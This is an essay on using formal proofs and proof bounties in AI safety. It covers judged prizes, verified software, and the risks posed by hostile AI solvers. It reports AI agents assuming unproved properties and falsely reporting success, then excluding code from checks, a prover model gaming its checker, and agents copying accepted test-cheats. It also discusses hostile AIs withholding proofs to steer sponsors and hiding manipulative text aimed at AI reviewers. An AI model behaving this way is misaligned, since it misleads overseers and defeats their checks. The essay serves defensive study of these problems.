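
Sponsors in this field have so far relied on judges. The research organization ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to Kosoy's programme submitted before October 2023. An entry had to contain a new theorem that was relevant and difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition "with an array of natural properties". The organizer would select three finalists, and a panel would score each out of 16. The highest-scoring entry would win the prize if it scored at least 12.

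The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran a contest in 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal roughly as getting an AI model to answer honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. A second program, the reporter, has access to the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault. The problem is to train the reporter to describe what happened rather than what a person watching the camera would believe.

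In an early round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals overall and $274,000 in awards, consisting of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800. Most entries explored ideas that the organizers had already considered.

A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample they had listed so far. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state changes only a little. If the thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera faster and faster, a reporter that imitates the human viewer will suddenly change its answer when the camera no longer catches the switch, while an honest reporter won't. The judges replied that the AI might store its beliefs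 as sentences, in which case inserting the word "not" would change its state only a little but its beliefs a lot. They still gave Marks a prize because this counterexample had not been on their list.

Other proposals received only an honourable mention because the judges thought the counterexample needed no substantial new assumption. The organizers admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. They also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal had little value.

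| What the judges had to decide | Could a proof checker decide it? |
|---|---|
| Is the theorem correct? (ALTER) | Yes, if the entrant writes it in Lean |
| Is it difficult to prove? (ALTER) | No, but the cost of an automated proof gives some idea |
| Is it new and relevant? (ALTER) | No |
| Does a definition have natural properties? (ALTER) | It can confirm properties that somebody has listed |
| Does a proposal overcome the known counterexamples? (ELK) | Only if somebody first defines honesty, knowledge and the permitted training methods |
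| Does a new counterexample need an implausible assumption? (ELK) | No |

A proof checker would have been little use in the ELK contest because most proposals were strategies and most counterexamples were stories about how a network might work. If somebody supplied the missing definitions, a counterexample would become a disproof that Lean could check. But people would still disagree about whether the definitions described real AI systems, and much of the judging was about questions of that kind.

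A machine can also score an entry without checking a proof. jamesrahenry describes the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which has more than $150,000 in prizes and probably comes from the same organization. Contestants receive a randomly generated network with 32 layers and must estimate its average outputs from the weights, with too little compute to get an accurate answer by running the network many times. The organizers have enough compute to do this, so they can measure each entrant's error. The scores show which method works best on the test networks, without anyone having to decide what counts as an explanation of a network, but they give no guarantee about other networks.

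### The case for verification on a large scale

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the most ambitious plan for using proofs in AI safety, and it mostly leaves alignment theory aside. It proposes that an AI system come with three things: a mathematical model of the part of the world it affects, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. In a bounty, the sponsor would write the model and specification, and the solver would deliver the system and proof.

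Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could deliver economic benefits under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the second version, from May 2026, which no longer relies on timely international agreement and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models to verification tools, because AI had improved faster than ARIA had expected.

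Ammann argues that AI agents can now write more software in an hour than a human team used to write in months, and that people's ability to check it has not kept up. If agents also write the proofs, a small team can oversee far more work, because it only has to read the specifications and assumptions. Earlier projects suggest that verification is worthwhile. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs took too much labour to repeat for most software, but AI may change that.

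ARIA wants to extend the method to power grids, medical devices and supply chains. A typical specification would limit how much a system raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a grid controller, a sponsor might post the statement that, in a given model of the grid, using the controller raises the yearly probability of a blackout by at most one in 10,000. Lean could check the proof, but engineers would have to decide whether the model includes the storms and equipment failures that matter.

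Ammann doesn't propose bounties, but the plan would produce a great many statements that people could post. It would also make good statements scarcer than proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe the same shift in commercial verification. They write that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard work moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

### The shortage of definitions

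The strongest objection to bounties for alignment theory is that the field has not yet reached the stage of formalization. The Manifund applicant, a trained mathematician who wants to run such bounties, raises this objection and says the difficulty lies in turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. People would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they have no good mathematical definition of "safe".

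The application to Manifund is therefore mostly for other work. The applicant would write Lean statements of existing results by people such as Kosoy and John Wentworth, together with short articles in ordinary mathematical language, and let AI systems fill in the proofs. The applicant lists the bounty programme among the ideas to try if time is left over. The applicant asked for at least $7,000, for two months, and at most $30,000, for six. By July 2026 nobody had offered any money, although this may be due to the applicant or the website as much as to the idea.

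Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection in 2021. He agreed that people need to be able to state theorems about advanced AI, but thought this was nowhere near enough, partly because it is so hard to write down realistic assumptions about, for example, biased humans. Another participant answered that nobody plans to prove theorems about particular datasets. He said a theory built on general assumptions can show which factors make an AI system vulnerable, and experiments can then supply the numbers. He added that engineers can choose designs that are easier to prove things about. This is a good defence of theory, but it doesn't help a sponsor who has to write a challenge file today.

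The Manifund applicant answers that the preparation is worthwhile in itself. People would gain practice in writing definitions without AI help, which will matter more if AI systems become less trustworthy. They could also formalize conjectures now and try to settle them later, when computing is cheaper. The applicant suggests testing how well people can spot a deliberately misleading formal statement, which would be useful to any sponsor of proof bounties.

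Funders can pay for definitions in other ways. ALTER's prize explicitly rewarded them. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 grants of up to £500,000 each, including one for Kosoy's programme and one for Francis Rhys Ward to formalize the ELK problem. If the ELK project succeeds, it may produce conjectures that a sponsor could post.

A formal challenge can help with definitions too. The sponsor lists the properties a good definition should have and pays for any definition proved to have them all. Logical induction would have suited this approach, since many of its desirable properties follow from a single criterion. The sponsor should also pay for a proof that no definition can have all the listed properties, because that would show researchers which of them conflict.

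Solvers would probably begin by submitting degenerate definitions, like the language in which every action earns nothing. Each of these would reveal a property missing from the list, so the sponsor should expect them and start with a small reward. At $500 each, ten of them would cost $5,000, less than the average ELK prize.

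## What a checked proof does and does not protect against when the solver is an AI

Suppose the solver is an AI system that wants to harm the sponsor. The argument for buying its proofs anyway goes like this:

1. The sponsor fixes the statement, and the AI can't change it.
2. The sponsor accepts nothing from the AI except a proof of that statement.
3. The checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them.
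4. So the AI can only withhold a proof or hand over a true result.

Paul Christiano (2010) examined this idea in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a thought experiment about a hostile genie whose every message must pass through a filter. The unsorry project has relied on it in practice since June 2026. Volunteers run AI agents on their own computers, and the agents' Lean proofs go into a shared library if the kernel accepts them. The library gained 2,349 proofs in less than two weeks without anyone vetting the agents.

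Premise 3 holds fairly well for Lean, apart from soundness bugs, but less well for tools that trust large automated solvers. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports soundness defects in five such solvers, including z3, which the Rust verifier Verus depends on. As with Agora's bounty hunters, the answer "none" is the hard one to check. Philipp therefore extended z3 to write a certificate for each such answer. Checkers that had themselves been verified accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. With certificates like these, a sponsor could accept Verus proofs from strangers, but would still have to trust part of Verus.

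A checker also has to withstand solvers that are better than today's. *Provably safe systems* (2023) assumes that a future adversary will be at least as capable as today's AI.

### A fixed statement can still be wrong

A sponsor can satisfy premise 1 by keeping the challenge file where the solver can't reach it. This takes more care when the AI works inside the sponsor's systems. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote every program and proof, a person reviewed the specifications, and software then blocked the agents from editing them. In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack. The software that enforced the procedure let attacks through in six places, which Philipp then repaired.

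Philipp points out that freezing a specification doesn't make it correct. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes two mistakes in the specification of a post-quantum encryption scheme in libcrux, a cryptographic library that CE Labs presents as formally verified. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with CE Labs, but anyone can check the arithmetic. One mistake is in a function that expands a compressed number by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, the function should add half of 2ᵈ before dividing, then drop the remainder. The specification always adds 1664 instead, so when d is 1 it turns 0 into 832.

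The mistake had been in the specification since August 2024. The library's program computes the right number, so it doesn't match the specification. A solver paid to write a program that matches it would have had to write one that computes the wrong number.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

Premise 2 fails when the sponsor buys a program, because the sponsor must then run code the AI wrote. The theorem covers only part of what the code does, so a hostile author could put harmful behavior in the part it doesn't cover.

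Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so it doesn't guarantee any compression. According to slides from Lean (2026), the program also passed zlib's test suite, which gives some evidence that it works as intended. The theorem also doesn't cover decompressing files that lean-zip did not produce, such as one from an attacker.

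kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had it attack the program over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs on altered inputs, Claude found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two bugs around it. The part that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered, believed whatever file size an archive declared, so a 156-byte file could crash the program by claiming to hold several exabytes. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every compiled Lean program. A size calculation could overflow, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. Lean's release notes (2026) list a fix on 14 April.

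The proofs removed a whole class of faults from the code they covered, which is a good result for verification. But the agents that wrote lean-zip were presumably trying to do a good job. A hostile solver could deliberately put a fault in the archive reader and submit the same valid proof.

Software can also pass every proof and still do the wrong thing. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write a collection of security software, and an automated prover confirmed all 49,280 properties it checked. For most of the collection, these properties meant only that the program would not crash or read outside its memory. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the session keys. The code passed its proofs and the connection opened normally, but the first encrypted message failed in a test with OpenSSH, the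 standard implementation. Such a test catches accidental mistakes because they usually break something, but it probably wouldn't reveal a deliberate weakness that leaves communication intact.

A sponsor takes much less risk by buying proofs about an existing program that the solver can't edit. If the solver must supply the program, the sponsor should specify the program's behaviour on every input, including malformed ones, and still run it in a sandbox.

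### True theorems about the wrong machine

A theorem about a system is about a mathematical description of that system. Although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, it can't identify where the description differs from the actual system.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrate this with neural networks. They built networks that use a computer's rounding errors to detect the precision and order of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. If solvers may choose the network, as in Zac Hatfield-Dodds's contest, a hostile solver could submit a network like this with a correct proof about its behaviour in exact arithmetic.

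Proofs about conventional programs have similar gaps. An encryption program that is proved to return the right output can still reveal the key through how long it takes to run. Philipp's agents tested for such timing leaks but did not prove there were none, and their proofs also relied on the compiler translating the programs correctly.

Philipp's later project attaches to each product a list of everything a user still has to trust, and software compares part of the list with the code. A sponsor should publish such a list with every challenge about a real system. The sponsor could then pay solvers for showing that an assumption on the list is false, which would be an ordinary bug bounty.

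### Explanations that nobody checked

Few people will read a long formal proof. Most will read a summary, and an AI solver can write one that overstates the theorem. For example, it might prove that a program never writes outside its own memory and attach a note saying that the sandbox is secure. The kernel checks only the proof, but the person deciding whether to use the sandbox may read only the note.

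Honest projects have this problem too. In libcrux, Symbolic Software also found a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, always fit in a single bit. The default build accepted the lemma without checking it, but the documentation marked the module's correctness proof as complete. In Philipp's experiment with security software, an agent that couldn't prove some properties told the prover to assume them and then reported success. A person noticed, but after Philipp banned the practice, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead.

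Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, expect machine proofs to become too large for anyone to read. They propose requiring every proof to have at least one simplified version that a reader can follow, with a measure of how far it departs from the original. That would help, but until such a measure exists, the sponsor should write the public summary itself before any proof arrives. At that point the sponsor already knows what the theorem covers, and no solver has had a chance to influence the wording.

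Christiano worried about a more extreme case, in which a valid proof contains a message that manipulates whoever reads it. His first remedy was a filter that reports only whether the proof is valid. This suits a sponsor who just wants to know that a theorem is true, but some winning proofs need to be read to check for soundness bugs. A practical compromise is to remove all comments and replace the solver's lemma names with numbers before any person or AI reviews the file, since an AI reviewer might follow instructions hidden in it.

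### Choosing which theorems to prove

Christiano then tried to take away the AI's choice between valid proofs. The sponsor would ask for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on until the filter returned success. Next, the sponsor would ask whether a proof of that length could start with 0, then what the next digit could be, until only one proof was left. A more efficient search would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. He later withdrew the scheme. It depended on the AI always producing a proof when it could, and he had no way to show that it would.

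The same difficulty affects a list of bounties. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* warns that an AI could withhold some proofs to influence which questions people ask next, and calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. The AI could steer the sponsor toward an outcome it wanted even though every theorem it proved would be true.

Suppose a company has ten equally useful designs for a control system and posts the same safety theorem for each. It will build the first design for which somebody proves the theorem. One design has a flaw that the theorem doesn't cover. A solver that works through the list in random order gives the company a 10 per cent chance of building the flawed design. A hostile solver that can prove all ten theorems will submit only the proof for the flawed design, and the chance rises to 100 per cent.

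Competition reduces the risk. If an honest rival picks designs at random and has an even chance of finishing first, the company builds the flawed one 55 per cent of the time. If the company instead waits until it has proofs that five designs are safe, then picks one of them at random, the chance is at most 20 per cent. Posting the designs one at a time in random order doesn't help if the company moves on whenever nobody responds, because a hostile solver without rivals can stay silent until the flawed design comes up.

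*Pivotal acts* also suggests committing in advance to a sequence of questions and running different AI systems on problems of varying difficulty to detect any that hold back. Both are hard to do well because nobody knows in advance how difficult an open problem is. A sponsor's simplest protection is never to treat an unclaimed bounty as evidence that the theorem is false or the design unsafe.

### Proofs that contain an attack

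A correct proof can be dangerous because of the information it contains. A solver can disprove the claim that a program never writes outside its memory by giving an input that makes it do so, and that input may be most of a working attack. A proof that someone can break a certain cipher quickly would normally describe how to break it. *Pivotal acts* mentions finding software vulnerabilities and breaking ciphers among the obvious uses for an AI that can only return checkable answers.

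This complicates two useful rules for bounties, paying for disproofs and publishing winning proofs. A sponsor who followed both rules for software in use would in effect pay for attacks and then publish them. Sponsors should instead handle such disproofs like bug bounty reports. The solver publishes only a fingerprint of the file and reveals the file itself privately. The sponsor releases it after the developers have fixed the program and users have had time to update. Bolton Bailey's cryptographic certificates, which show that a proof exists without revealing it, would also be more useful here than for ordinary theorems.

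If a statement would be dangerous whichever way the answer came out, the sponsor shouldn't post it.

### What proof rewards can teach an AI

Companies train AI provers by rewarding them when a checker accepts their output, and a public list of formal challenges with a free checker is convenient material for this training. If the checker has a loophole, training may teach the AI to use it. The AI learns nothing from the bounty itself, which is paid to a person or company.

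Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe a case. During training, their model's success rate suddenly shot up at around the 80th step. The checker confirmed that each file compiled and still contained the target theorem, but it let the model change the surrounding definitions and commands, and the model had learned to cheat by doing so. The team wrote a stricter checker and resumed training from the 80th step. They then compared the cheating model with the retrained one on 1,024 problems:

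| Check | Cheating model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| No cheating found by the stricter checker | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The retrained model scored much worse on the old checks but produced about 75% more genuine proofs. It still cheated sometimes, since more than a quarter of its proofs that passed the old checks failed the new one.

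Replacing Lean with an approximation that needs less computation can let many invalid proofs through. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes training with learned models that predict whether Lean would accept a proof. After 250 steps, one weak predictor accepted 74.1 per cent of invalid proofs and another accepted 99.6 per cent. A better predictor worked almost as well as Lean alone, with Lean still scoring about 43 per cent of the attempts.

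A model that learns to cheat on proofs may also misbehave on other tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then behaved badly on unrelated ones. Nobody has shown this for a model trained on Lean proofs, but the possibility is a good reason for sponsors to publish Comparator's settings with each challenge, so that companies that train models on the challenges use a strict checker.

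### Copying a cheat that somebody accepted

AI agents may also pick up cheating from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, in which software marked each program accepted or rejected.

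These results come from several of the experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

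Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but some teams started cheating without a planted example. The cause was a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without the sentence.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. Cheating varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

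A proof bounty resembles these experiments in that the sponsor promises to pay for whatever the checker accepts. The differences are large, though. Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, whereas a provable theorem has an honest proof, so the closest equivalent is a bounty on a theorem that is false or too hard for the solver. Comparator also rejects most tricks, and rivals don't usually see each other's files before the sponsor pays. The 94 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast for bounties, but it is a reason for sponsors to be careful about what they put on a public list of winners. If the list includes a proof that exploited a mistake, agents that consult it will find both a method and a sign that the sponsor approves.

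Warnings also worked better when the cheat had not been marked as accepted. When an honest agent warned its team about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of the agents who saw both the cheat and the warning cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. A sponsor who waits a week before paying should therefore also wait before listing a proof as accepted, and should post any objections in the meantime. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops others from copying it.

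Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

### Does paying for proofs speed up AI?

In December 2024 the charity Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets launched a $9.2 million fund for AI tools in mathematics. One reader questioned, in a forum response to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Announcement AI for Math Fund*, whether people should want to advance AI for mathematics at all. Better provers might speed up automated AI research, and the money might draw mathematicians into making AI more capable.

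A defender of the fund replied that plans for AI with mathematical safety guarantees need good provers, and that programming ability accelerates AI research more than proving ability does. The critics considered those plans too speculative to justify the risk. One suggested developing the safety methods first and adding AI provers once somebody had built them for other reasons. The defender said that this was the idea, but that it needed some advances in AI to work.

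According to UCLA's *AI for Math Fund awards Raghu Meka*, the fund received 280 submissions, and XTX Markets doubled its contribution, bringing the total to $18 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* says another round opened in March 2026.

The training results for LongCat-Flash-Prover give a little evidence on whether proof skills carry over to other abilities. It did slightly worse than an earlier general model from the same team on six of eight tests of general reasoning, and slightly better on two. On one of the tests, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 79.2 per cent and the earlier model scored 80.5. These results cover only one model, and they don't remove the worry that a good prover could be directly useful for AI research.

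The objection is weaker against bounties than against the fund, which pays people to build AI tools. A hundred bounties of $10,000 would cost at most $1 million, and companies already have provers that can do far harder mathematics than most such theorems require. Prizes on the scale of Justin Sun's are more likely to affect what companies build. A sponsor who shares the critics' concern can write and test the statements now, and wait to post each bounty until provers already on sale have a reasonable chance of proving the theorem.
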